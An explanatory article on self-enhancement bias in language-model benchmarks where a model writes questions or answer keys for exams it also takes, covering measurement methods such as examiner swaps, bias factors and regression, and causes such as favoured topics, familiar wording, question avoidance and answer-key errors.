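# Self-enhancement bias when a model writes the test questions for models it competes against

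## Exams in which the examiner also competes

People who build, buy or regulate large language models compare them using exams, in which every model answers the same questions and is ranked by its scores or wins. Increasingly, a language model also writes the questions. This model is the examiner, and the models being ranked are the contestants. In some exams, the examiner is also a contestant. Self-enhancement bias is the tendency of such an exam to favour the model that wrote it, so it can arise only when one model has both roles.

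*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a small trial of this arrangement in its simplest form. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote thirty mathematics questions and then debated them with Claude-3-Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic. The two models answered, criticised each other's answers and posed follow-up questions, and a committee of five other models voted for the winner. GPT-4-Turbo won 80% of the time. When the two debated thirty questions written by Haiku, GPT-4-Turbo won 76.92%. Each model therefore did about three points better on its own questions. This could easily be chance, since a single debate in thirty accounts for 3.3 points. GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger that a modest bias could not have changed the ranking, but three points could decide the order of two closely matched models.

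Those percentages are win rates, the share of its contests that a contestant wins. A win rate depends on the opposition, so evaluators with many contestants usually convert results into ratings. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, moves points from loser to winner after each contest, with more points moving when the result is less expected. A lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The Bradley-Terry model fits all the results at once, giving each contestant a strength *s* such that *i* beats *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). On the Elo scale, GPT-4-Turbo led by 241 points on its own questions and by 209 on Haiku's.

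To check a whole ranking, evaluators compute its rank correlation with one they trust. They usually use Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when the two orders agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 92.14% between their ranking of fifteen models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. Even such a high figure is weak evidence against self-enhancement bias. If two rankings of fifteen models were otherwise identical, but one model had lifted itself from fourth place to first and pushed three rivals down a place each, the coefficient would still be 0.98.

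### The four jobs in an automated exam

An exam usually has questions, an answer key, contestants, and a judge who grades the answers or picks the better of two. A multiple-choice test can be graded by a program that compares letters, though, and a request for a travel blog post has no answer key. Auto-Arena mostly separates these roles. One model writes the questions, the best-performing judge supplies a reference answer for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and the judging committee excludes both debaters and other models from their families, meaning the same developer's line. However, the model that writes the questions also debates over them.

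Self-enhancement bias gets its name from cases where a model both writes the questions and answers them. Even without being instructed to, the model may choose subjects it performs well on, or phrase questions in ways that it parses more easily than its rivals do.

A less obvious hazard arises when a model writes the answer key for a test it also takes, because it can gain marks unfairly even if no judge favours it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Silencer* that a model that makes an error when writing the key tends to make the same error when taking the test. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the model enters 14 in the key. If it answers 14 again during the test, it gets the mark, while a rival that correctly answers 12 does not.

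A model that both answers questions and judges the answers may favour its own. A model that writes the questions and answer key without competing does not directly favour any competitor, but it may avoid questions it cannot answer, which limits the exam's difficulty to roughly its own level. If that model also competes, this limit gives it an advantage.

### Why evaluators use models as examiners

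Fixed tests can lose their ability to separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 standard published benchmarks to see whether each could still do so. They divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap to get *R*, then computed an index, e^(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. The index tends towards finding saturation because it treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, but the order of the benchmarks changed little when the team varied that choice.

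Saturation is a reason to write new questions, but it doesn't obviously justify having models write them. In the same sample, expert-curated tests resisted saturation better than others of similar age, and the fully machine-written tests were too recent to judge.

Leakage is a stronger reason to use fresh questions. A published test can end up in a model's training text, and the model's score then reflects memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out that item's complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test,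 and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This penalty is harsh because the model might have solved some of those items without having memorized them, but nobody can now tell from those tests how many.

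Questions written on the day of the exam avoid most of this, but not all of it. Zhao and colleagues searched the web for 100 of their examiner's questions and found only 2% verbatim, against 42% for the popular benchmark MMLU. By a looser test of similar meaning, the figures were 28% and 41%, so a model's new questions often closely resemble old ones.

Model-written questions can cost much less than expert-written ones, but the saving is smaller for harder material. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 graduate-level questions, drew on nearly 1,000 experts and a prize pool of $500,000, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. That is $200 a question in prizes alone. The model-written reasoning problems of *A2RBench* (2026) cost 1.6 cents each, against an estimated $25 to $50 for a hand-made puzzle of the ARC type, a visual test of abstract reasoning. A new seed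 problem costs 19 cents, but the system lowers the cost per problem by generating many variants from rules it has already validated. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), the examiner must carry out a scientific analysis to produce each question, and the cost ran from $22 to $114 per question, which saves little compared with a human expert. *EvalBuilder* (2026) scores model agents on whether they can build a cheap exam that preserves the ranking of an expensive one.

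Answer keys written by people can also be wrong. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's research-level problems, but the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Organisers want a strong model to write the exam, but the strongest models are also the ones that everybody wants to see ranked. Yuan and colleagues argue that as models match and pass human ability, the author of a useful test has to be ever more capable. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) needed texts for a translation exam in languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. Three open models (Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen3-32B) failed to write usable ones, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 served as both examiners and contestants. Scores also depend on which strong model writes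 the questions. In *AutoSciBench*, models solved 75.4% of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and 66.2% of those by Claude Opus 4.8. An organiser can bar the examiner from the contest, but the ranking then lacks one of the models its readers most want to see. Some designs instead make every contestant an examiner, as in *The Token Games* (2026), where models set programming puzzles for each other.

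### Biased questions and biased judges

Two biases can raise the score of an examiner that also competes, and they need different remedies. The first is in the questions and their answer key, and it persists even if a flawless human grades the answers. The second is judge-side self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote itself. Researchers have studied this bias far more, and it can appear even when humans wrote all the questions.

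The best recent measurement comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without names and in random order. To measure bias, the researchers took the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank its own author gave it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing well does not by itself make a model look biased. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simpler statistic, how often a judge ranks its own answer above a rival's, would have been misleading. Claude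 Opus 5 did so 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B did so only 30.2% of the time and still overrated itself by 0.73 positions. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions, and hiding the names did not remove it. The physicians' own review of the answers is incomplete, so it is unclear whether the outside judges ranked them correctly.

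Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of what earlier studies called self-preference is poor judging. A model that could not solve a problem is also likely to misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. They therefore took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model, and checked whether the judge's vote changed. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B supported its own inferior answers 23.3 points more than the substitutes. On news summaries, GPT-4 supported its own 17.8 points less. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the earlier results stayed statistically significant. The objection partly applies to the medical study too. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own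 at 4.5 on average, which would look like self-preference in the Qwen models, whose answers usually came near the bottom. Poor judging cannot explain the results for Claude Opus 5 or the two GPT models. The outside judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, where random ranking would also put them, but Sol ranked them close to the top. Self-preference is therefore real in at least some strong judges, but smaller in many others than the older figures suggest.

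Barring contestants from judging their own answers removes only part of the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. An answer still received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges. This is a good reason for Auto-Arena's rule against judges from a contestant's own family.

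A neutral judge does not remove the bias that comes from the examiner writing the questions. Xu and colleagues separated this bias from judging bias in their translation exam. They measured a model's advantage as the difference between its rank in its own exam and its average rank in its two rivals' exams. When the examiner only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, its advantage was 0.12 of a rank for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude. When the examiner also judged, the figures rose to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55, and each of the three models came first in its own exam. By these numbers, an independent judge would have removed most of Claude's advantage but only about a fifth of GPT-4.1's.

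## How to measure whether an examiner favours itself

To measure self-enhancement bias, an evaluator starts with a score matrix, which has one row per exam and one column per contestant. The diagonal holds each model's score on the exam it wrote. In the invented example below, models A and B each write an exam, and both models take both exams plus a neutral one that neither wrote.

| Exam | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
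| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by A | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| Written by B | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Neutral | 75 | 67 | 8 |

A's 84 on its own exam is the highest score in the table, but that alone doesn't prove the exam favours A, because A may be a strong model or its exam may be easy. Comparing A with B on A's exam controls for difficulty, since both answer the same questions, but A may lead because it is better. Comparing A's scores on the two exams controls for ability, but A's exam may be the easier one. In this second comparison, A scores 14 points higher on its own exam than on B's, while B scores 2 points lower on its own exam than on A's. Yet the two exams favour their examiners by the same amount, as the neutral exam will show.

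*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use live software tools, compares each model's success rate on tasks written by its own family with its rate on the rest. GLM-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, a gap of 25.5 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 28.2 points. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on their own families' tasks, by 19 and 18.5 points respectively. The average gap was 0.5 points, and the researchers concluded that there was no systematic self-preference. Differences in difficulty tend to cancel out in this average, because a family that writes easy tasks raises its own model's gap and lowers everyone else's, but they still affect each individual model's gap. GLM may have written tasks that suit GLM, or it may just have written easy ones. Finding out would require checking how the other models did on GLM's tasks.

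Comparing an examiner's family with outsiders on a single exam is no more reliable. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had four model families write exams about finding flaws in short texts. Averaged over all four exams, Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 60.0% and Claude-3.5-Haiku 19.5%, so whether Claude's exam appeared to favour Claude's family would depend largely on whether the comparison included Haiku.

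### The two-model swap

In the example, A leads by 14 points on its own exam and by 2 on B's. Swapping the examiner therefore changes A's lead by 12 points. Difficulty can't explain this, since both contestants take the same exam each time, and ability can't either, since they are the same two models. Let *L* be A's real lead, and let *a* and *b* be the own-question advantages of A and B. Then:

- On A's exam, *L* + *a* = 14.
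- On B's exam, *L* − *b* = 2.

Subtracting one line from the other gives *a* + *b* = 12. The swap alone can't show how to divide those 12 points between A and B, and either model could account for all of them. On the neutral exam, *L* is 8, so *a* and *b* are both 6. The neutral exam also explains why B's score on its own exam looked ordinary. A scored 75 on the neutral exam and 70 on B's, so B's exam was 5 points harder, and B's 6-point advantage raised its own score by only 1.

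Evaluators can also run the swap with win rates, as Zhao and colleagues did in their small trial for Auto-Arena. One model's win is the other's loss, so the change in win rate combines both models' advantages in one number.

The calculation assumes that the effects add, so an own-question advantage is worth the same number of points regardless of the exam's difficulty or the contestant's ability. This assumption fails near the top of the scale. Xu and colleagues tried their translation exam on Chinese-to-English texts, with marks from 1 to 6. On Gemini's exam, Gemini averaged 6.000 and its two rivals 5.998 each. Gemini could not have scored higher even if the texts suited it, so an exam this easy can't show that its examiner is fair.

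Statisticians often use log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, A's lead is 0.81 on its own exam, 0.09 on B's and 0.39 on the neutral one. A's advantage is 0.42 and B's is 0.30, although the two are equal in percentage points. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the results.

With three contestants, the neutral exam is no longer necessary. Suppose a third model, C, writes an exam on which A scores 77 and B scores 69. B scored 70 on A's exam, so A's exam is one point easier than C's. A should therefore have scored 78 on its own exam. It scored 84, so its estimated advantage is again 6 points. This estimate relies on C's exam being fair to both A and B. If C came from A's developer and its questions gave A an extra 4 points, A would score 81 on C's exam, and the estimate of A's advantage on its own exam would fall to 2.

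### Using a human-written exam as the yardstick

Yuan and colleagues use a human-written exam as their neutral exam. To correct for difficulty, they divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same exam:

relative score = model's score ÷ mean score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own exam − relative score on the human-written exam

In the example, with B as the only reference model, A's relative score is 84/70 = 1.20 on its own exam and 75/67 = 1.12 on the neutral one, so its self-bias is 0.08. Yuan and colleagues applied the formula to seven models, which served as examiners, contestants and reference models. On mathematics, self-bias averaged 0.103, which means that a model's score, as a percentage of the reference average, was on average about 10 points higher on its own exam than on the human-written one. They later changed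 the wording, the subjects and the answer key one at a time to divide this figure among three causes.

The measure assumes that the human exam shows the models' true abilities, but it can mislead if a model saw some of the questions in training. Yuan and colleagues used MATH, a published set of competition problems, for mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for language understanding. Models may have memorised parts of either. If A had seen some of the human exam and scored 81 on it instead of 75, its lead there would be 14, the same as on its own exam. A's own-question advantage would then appear to be 0 and B's would appear to be 12, so the leak would hide A's bias and exaggerate B's.

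Yuan and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. Some models did relatively worse on most of the model-written exams than on the human one, which gave them negative bias almost everywhere. The team checked for leaks with ConStat, which predicts a model's score on one exam from its scores on others and flags the model if its real score is too high. ConStat flagged two of the seven models in mathematics (DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B) and four in language understanding. But this check is partly circular. Its predictions came from synthetic exams, so ConStat would also flag a model if those exams happened to suit it badly. A new, unpublished human-written exam would be a better baseline, if the organiser can afford one.

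Dividing by the reference average also makes the result depend on how hard the exam is. A model might be one unit of log-odds better than the reference models on every exam, with no advantage on its own questions. If the reference models average 70% on the human exam, it scores 86%, a ratio of 1.23. If it then writes a harder exam on which they average 50%, it scores 73%, a ratio of 1.46. The formula gives it a self-bias of 0.23, more than twice the average that Yuan and colleagues measured, entirely because the second exam is harder. The error is reversed for a model weaker than the reference models, so averages over many models are safer than the figure for any one of them.

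### Using the other contestants' exams as the yardstick

If there is no human exam to rely on, the other contestants' exams can take its place. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, defined a measure of this type, the bias factor, before either Yuan and colleagues or Xu and colleagues published theirs. They first subtract the average score of all contestants on an exam from the model's score:

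margin = model's score − mean score of all contestants on that exam

bias factor = margin on its own exam − mean margin on the other models' exams

In the example, A is 7 points above the average on its own exam and 1 point above it on B's, so its bias factor is 6. B is 1 point below the average on its own exam and 7 below on A's, which also gives 6. These match the figures from the neutral exam only by coincidence, because with two contestants the bias factor always splits the total evenly, even if all 12 points come from A's advantage on its own exam. An examiner's inflated score also raises the exam average from which its margin is measured. If effects add and there are *n* contestants, a model's bias factor equals (*n* − 1)/*n* of its own advantage plus 1/*n* of its rivals' average advantage. With six models, the rivals' average has a weight of one sixth, so it distorts the result only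 slightly.

Maheshwari and colleagues used six models on six datasets, covering tasks such as working out what a customer wants or finding names in a text. Mixtral-8x7B had the highest average bias factor, 0.061 on a scale where the best possible score is 1. Most of that came from a single dataset of tweets, where its bias factor was 0.223. Its average across the other five was 0.03. The published average for Llama-3-70B, −0.095, is the sum of its six values, and the correct average is −0.016.

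Xu and colleagues use ranks because their grading methods have different scales:

self-bias = rank on its own exam − mean rank on the other models' exams

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative result means a model does better on its own exam than on its rivals'. The table below gives the average ranks from the translation exam, for translations from four languages into English.

| Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank | GPT-4.1's rank | Claude Opus 4's rank |
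| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Written by Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. The same calculation gives −0.261 for Gemini and about −0.294 for GPT-4.1. These three results match the published figures for models that both wrote the texts and judged the translations, so the original caption must be mistaken in describing the ranks as coming from models that acted only as judges. The published figures for judging alone are −0.303 for Claude, −0.302 for Gemini and −0.443 for GPT-4.1.

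Ranks also need correcting for differences between exams, which the formula doesn't do. With three contestants and no ties, the ranks on every exam would average 2. Here they average between 1.36 and 1.50, so many translations must have tied and shared the better rank. Claude's exam has the lowest average, which improves everyone's rank on it, including Claude's. Subtracting each exam's average rank first, as in the bias factor, gives a bias of −0.44 for Claude, −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and −0.26 for Gemini. All three still favour themselves, but Claude's bias is no longer much larger than GPT-4.1's.

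Ranks can also make a fair examiner look biased. Suppose A and B are equally good, A's exam is fair, and B always ranks first on its own exam. A's average rank is 1.5 on its own exam and 2 on B's. The formula gives both A and B a self-bias of −0.5.

The measure treats a model's average rank on its rivals' exams as its true rank, but those exams may give different ranks. In translation from Bemba to English, GPT-4.1's average rank was 1.18 on its own exam, 1.21 on Gemini's and 1.54 on Claude's. Its self-bias is therefore about −0.2, nearly all of it due to Claude's exam. If Gemini's exam is the fair one, GPT-4.1 hardly favoured itself. Xu and colleagues resampled their 200 texts to get confidence intervals, and pointed out that each model's rank on its own exam was clearly better than its rivals' ranks on that exam. This confirms that each model came first on its own exam, but the best model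 could do so without favouring itself. Self-bias depends on comparing the same model's ranks across exams, and GPT-4.1's interval on its own exam (1.12 to 1.23) overlaps with its interval on Gemini's (1.15 to 1.28).

The rivals might also agree and be wrong, for instance if two of them learned from similar text and write questions that suit each other. Xu and colleagues accept this and say they measure self-preference relative to other models, not distance from the truth.

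### Fitting every answer at once

A logistic regression uses the individual answers, and estimates ability, difficulty and own-question advantage together:

log-odds of a correct answer = contestant's ability − difficulty of the examiner's questions + *β* × own

Here "own" is 1 when the contestant wrote the question and 0 otherwise. If *β* is 0, models do no better on their own questions than their ability and the questions' difficulty would predict. Raising *e* to the power *β* gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.5, for example, would turn an expected score of 70% into about 78%.

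*The Token Games* used this method on its puzzle duels. A model must supply a working solution to each puzzle it writes, but only its opponent is tested on that puzzle. The researchers therefore replaced "own" with an indicator for whether a model from the solver's developer wrote the puzzle, and found no advantage. To see what chance alone could produce, they shuffled the developer labels among the models and compared the resulting estimates with the one from the real labels. This test is sensible when there are only a few developers, because thousands of puzzle attempts can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

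The regression can also give each question its own difficulty. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are the contestant's ability minus the question's difficulty. The paper left out every model's attempts at its own problems. An evaluator could use such a fit to predict each model's score on its own questions, then have the model answer them and compare. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5 and its own questions all have a difficulty of 0.5. It should get 73% of them right. If it gets 85%, its own-question advantage is 0.73 in log-odds, an odds ratio of about 2.1.

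This approach estimates how hard the questions are from the other contestants' answers. It works poorly when contestants are strong in different subjects, because the statistical model gives each contestant a single ability score. Suppose two models from one developer are both unusually good at cryptography, and one of them sets cryptography puzzles. The other will score higher than predicted on those puzzles, and *β* will be positive, even if nothing in the puzzles' wording or answer key favours it.

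A single *β* is also an average over all examiners, so large biases in opposite directions, like the gaps in *DynamicMCPBench*, could produce a *β* near 0. Estimating a separate *β* for each examiner avoids this, but bases each estimate on fewer answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) does this for self-preference in judges. Its regression controls for answer quality and estimates a separate bias for each judge, plus another for answers from the judge's family. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, a difference that a single estimate for all the judges would have hidden.

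### How many questions a measurement needs

Many tests for self-enhancement bias are too small to find it. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) asked models whether a given version of a software package satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote 60 questions each, and another 60 came from the official tests for the software that applies these rules. The researchers discarded the examiners' own answers, computed the answer key with two independent programs, and kept a question only if the programs agreed, so an examiner's mistakes could not end up in the key.

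GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own questions than on those of the other two examiners, a difference Chen and Liu report as not statistically significant. But with 60 of its own questions and 120 from the others, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the result is compatible with no bias or a very large one. The comparison also doesn't account for question difficulty. Gemini did significantly worse on its own questions, perhaps only because it wrote harder ones.

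An evaluator can work out the necessary size in advance. Suppose a model really wins 80% of its contests on its own exam and 75% on its rival's. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. The number of contests needed on each exam is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two win rates. With 0.80 and 0.75, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 decided contests per exam. Draws don't count. A fall from 80% to 70% would need only about 290 per exam, while a fall from 80% to 77.5% would need about 4,200. With 30 contests per exam, as in Auto-Arena's swap, the win rate would have to fall by about 33 points to give the same chance of detection.

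These figures assume that every contest is independent. Ten versions of the same puzzle provide little more information than one, and even 1,090 varied questions are evidence about only one exam if they all come from one run of one prompt. To learn whether the examiner tends to favour itself, the organiser needs several exams that the examiner wrote separately, and should calculate the uncertainty from the differences between those exams.

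## Why a model may do better on its own questions

The own-question advantage is a single number that can reflect the examiner's choice of subjects, its wording, its avoidance of questions it can't answer, or mistakes in its answer key. An organiser needs to know which of these caused it, because rewording a question, for example, won't correct a mistake in its answer key.

### Favourite subjects

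Different models ask about different things, even within the same subject. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Vicuna-13B each write 100 questions across the same 20 domains. They converted each question into numbers representing its meaning and plotted the questions in two dimensions. Questions from the same domain clustered together, but within a cluster the four models' questions tended to fall in different places. The study can't show whether any model does better on its own questions, because each model's exam went only to the other three.

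In *The Token Games*, each of 18 models proposed 714 puzzles on topics of its choice. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, gave each puzzle between five and six topic tags on average. Some models favoured broad topics. Bit manipulation, or working directly on the binary digits of a number, appeared in 80.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's puzzles, compared with 27.4% of all puzzles. Half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and 61.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's involved number theory.

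The researchers also identified each model's signature topic, the tag it used most heavily relative to the overall rate. No two models had the same one. The paper's text gives ratios between 7.9 and 19.0, while its table gives 5.9 to 18.0. Even a rare tag can have a high ratio. When 18 models write equal numbers of puzzles, any tag that only one of them uses has a ratio of 18, even if it appears just five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to write puzzles about lambda calculus, a formal notation for functions, but it wrote only 11 of them. Signature topics made up between 0.7% and 3.8% of a model's puzzles, too few to change its score much, though the broad preferences could matter more.

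A favourite subject helps the examiner only if its lead over its rivals is larger there than elsewhere. Suppose model A leads model B by 15 points on cryptography and by 5 points on everything else. On a neutral exam with 10% cryptography, A leads by 6 points. If A writes an exam with 50% cryptography, it leads by 10. The 4-point advantage is the extra share of cryptography multiplied by A's extra lead in it:

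(0.5 − 0.1) × (15 − 5) = 4

If model A led by 5 points in both areas, filling the whole exam with cryptography would not increase its lead. If A's lead were smaller than usual in its favourite subject, its own exam would understate its overall lead.

A model's favoured subject may also just make the exam harder for everyone. Three models that attempted the puzzles after the duels solved 94% of those about manipulating digits but only 45% of those about cryptography, so an examiner that favours cryptography will lower all the scores, including its own. *The Token Games* tested for a same-developer advantage and found none (the odds ratio was 1.03, well within chance), but models from one developer don't always favour the same topics. GPT-5.4 favoured hashing, which turns data into a short fingerprint, while GPT-5.5 favoured cryptography more generally. The test therefore provides little evidence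 about how a model performs on its own favoured topics.

### Familiar wording

A model may handle text better when it resembles what the model would have written. This would bias a test only if the model writing the questions has a recognisable style and that style helps it more than it helps the competing models.

Xu and colleagues looked for such styles in their translation exam using chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of characters two texts share. For each text, they averaged the scores against the five most similar texts by the same model, then did the same with each rival's texts (a measure they call chrF@K, where *K* is the number of texts averaged). In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts averaged 37.8 against its own other texts and at most 32.3 against a rival's, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap was 3.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 for Claude Opus 4. Each model's texts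 were more like each other than like its rivals' texts, even though the prompts assigned varied topics, styles and lengths.

In English, which all three models write fluently, the gap almost disappeared for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1 still had a gap of about 2 points, but it gained nothing from writing the English texts when an independent program scored the translations. A recognisable style alone therefore does not create an advantage.

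Some of the texts in Bemba and Aymara were badly repetitive. One Aymara passage by Gemini, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, yet Gemini translated it into normal English. Xu and colleagues counted a text as repetitive if it contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, which was true of 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. They argue that an examiner handles its own garbled output better than its rivals do, which raises its score.

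Their figures give this explanation only weak support. Converted from percentages to counts, they show that Gemini produced clean translations of 12 of its own 89 repetitive texts, while GPT-4.1 produced 8 and Claude 5. On GPT-4.1's 23 repetitive texts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini produced 4 each and Claude 5. Gemini's largest lead on its own repetitive texts was therefore seven clean translations, over Claude. If each of those seven lifted Gemini by two places, the most possible with three contestants, its average rank over all 400 texts would improve by 0.035, but its measured advantage in these two languages was about 0.2. Gemini may also have translated its repetitive texts better in ways that this count misses, but Claude, which wrote no such texts, showed a small advantage too.

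The filtering experiment tests the broader idea that monotonous texts favour the model that wrote them. From each model's 200 texts per language, Xu and colleagues took the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random. An independent program scored the translations. The table shows each examiner's advantage in ranks, averaged over Bemba and Aymara. A positive number means the exam favoured its examiner.

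| Texts in the exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 most alike | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.205 |
| 50 at random | 0.207 | 0.240 | 0.053 |
| 50 most varied | 0.170 | 0.195 | −0.045 |

All three models had a significantly smaller advantage on the most varied texts than on the most similar ones. Xu and colleagues describe the effect as strongest for Gemini and GPT-4.1, but in their results Claude's advantage fell the most, by 0.25 of a rank, compared with 0.07 for Gemini and 0.10 for GPT-4.1. Gemini and GPT-4.1 kept about two thirds of their advantage. When the examiner also judged the translations, choosing varied texts barely reduced GPT-4.1's advantage, from 0.280 to 0.265.

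This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the exam and the bias changed with it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because two texts about the same subject share words whatever their style, and the filter probably also removed many of the repetitive texts. A cleaner test would keep the subject and the correct answer fixed and change only the phrasing, as Yuan and colleagues did in an experiment described below.

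### Leaving out what the examiner cannot do

An examiner that avoids questions it can't answer gives itself an advantage even if every answer in its key is correct. Suppose models A and B can each solve 80% of the possible questions in a subject, and whether one can solve a question has no bearing on whether the other can. If A sets only questions it can solve, it scores 100% and B still scores 80%. Avoidance creates bias only to the extent that the contestants' weaknesses differ. If A and B have exactly the same weaknesses, they both score 100%, and the exam is just easier.

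Xu and colleagues looked for this effect by having the examiner write exam texts in two ways. In one, it wrote each text together with a reference translation, which might lead it to write only what it could translate. In the other, it wrote only the text. Their scoring program gives lower scores to better translations. When the examiner also wrote the reference, Gemini's score in Bemba improved from 8.49 to 2.73, GPT-4.1's from 5.33 to 4.76, and Claude's from 4.07 to 3.89. All three scores also improved in Aymara.

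Xu and colleagues conclude that writing a text and its reference translation together steers an examiner towards texts that suit its abilities as a translator. However, their comparison doesn't include the rivals' scores on the same texts, so the texts may simply have become easier for everyone. Gemini's large improvement could also mean that it produced fewer repetitive texts when it had to translate them. The bias itself gives little support to their conclusion. Taking away the reference made the texts harder to translate, but it didn't make the exam fairer. In Bemba, with the examiner also judging, the average advantage was 0.47 of a rank when the examiner wrote both text and reference, and 0.51 when it wrote only the text.

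*The Token Games* selects puzzles much more strictly, rejecting any puzzle if the model that wrote it can't supply a working solution. This eliminated 28.2% of all proposals and 74.8% of GPT-4o's. To check that the surviving puzzles were solvable, the researchers later had each model attempt its own again, without its notes. The models solved 90.0% of their own puzzles, while their opponents had solved 77.4% of the same ones.

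Part of that gap could come from ability, because stronger models tended to have more puzzles accepted and so carry more weight in the 90.0%. Weighting all 18 models equally removes most of this problem, since each then counts equally as an author and about equally as an opponent. The figures hardly change, at 90% for authors and 79% for opponents. Selection is a likely cause of this 11-point gap, because a puzzle was accepted only if its author had already solved it. Habit may also contribute, since a model that hides a number it often picks may pick the same number when it tries to solve the puzzle again.

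The results for individual models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of its own puzzles and its opponents solved 35.7% of them, but GPT-5.4 was also the strongest solver in the tournament. GPT-4o solved 90.0% of its own puzzles and only 20.8% of other models' puzzles, but it could only get very easy puzzles accepted, and its opponents did slightly better on those, solving 99.4%.

### Mistakes in the answer key

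Suppose models A and B each know the correct answer to 80 out of 100 questions, their errors are independent, and every question has four options. A writes the answer key. If A gives the same answers when it takes the exam, it scores 100. B matches the key on the 64 questions that both models get right, but loses marks for 16 correct answers because the key is wrong on those questions. Both models are wrong on another 4 questions, where B picks the same wrong option as A about a third of the time, which adds 1.3 marks. B therefore scores about 65, and two equally good models appear to be 35 points apart.

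The key harms better models too. A contestant that answered all 100 questions correctly would score 80 and finish 20 points behind A.

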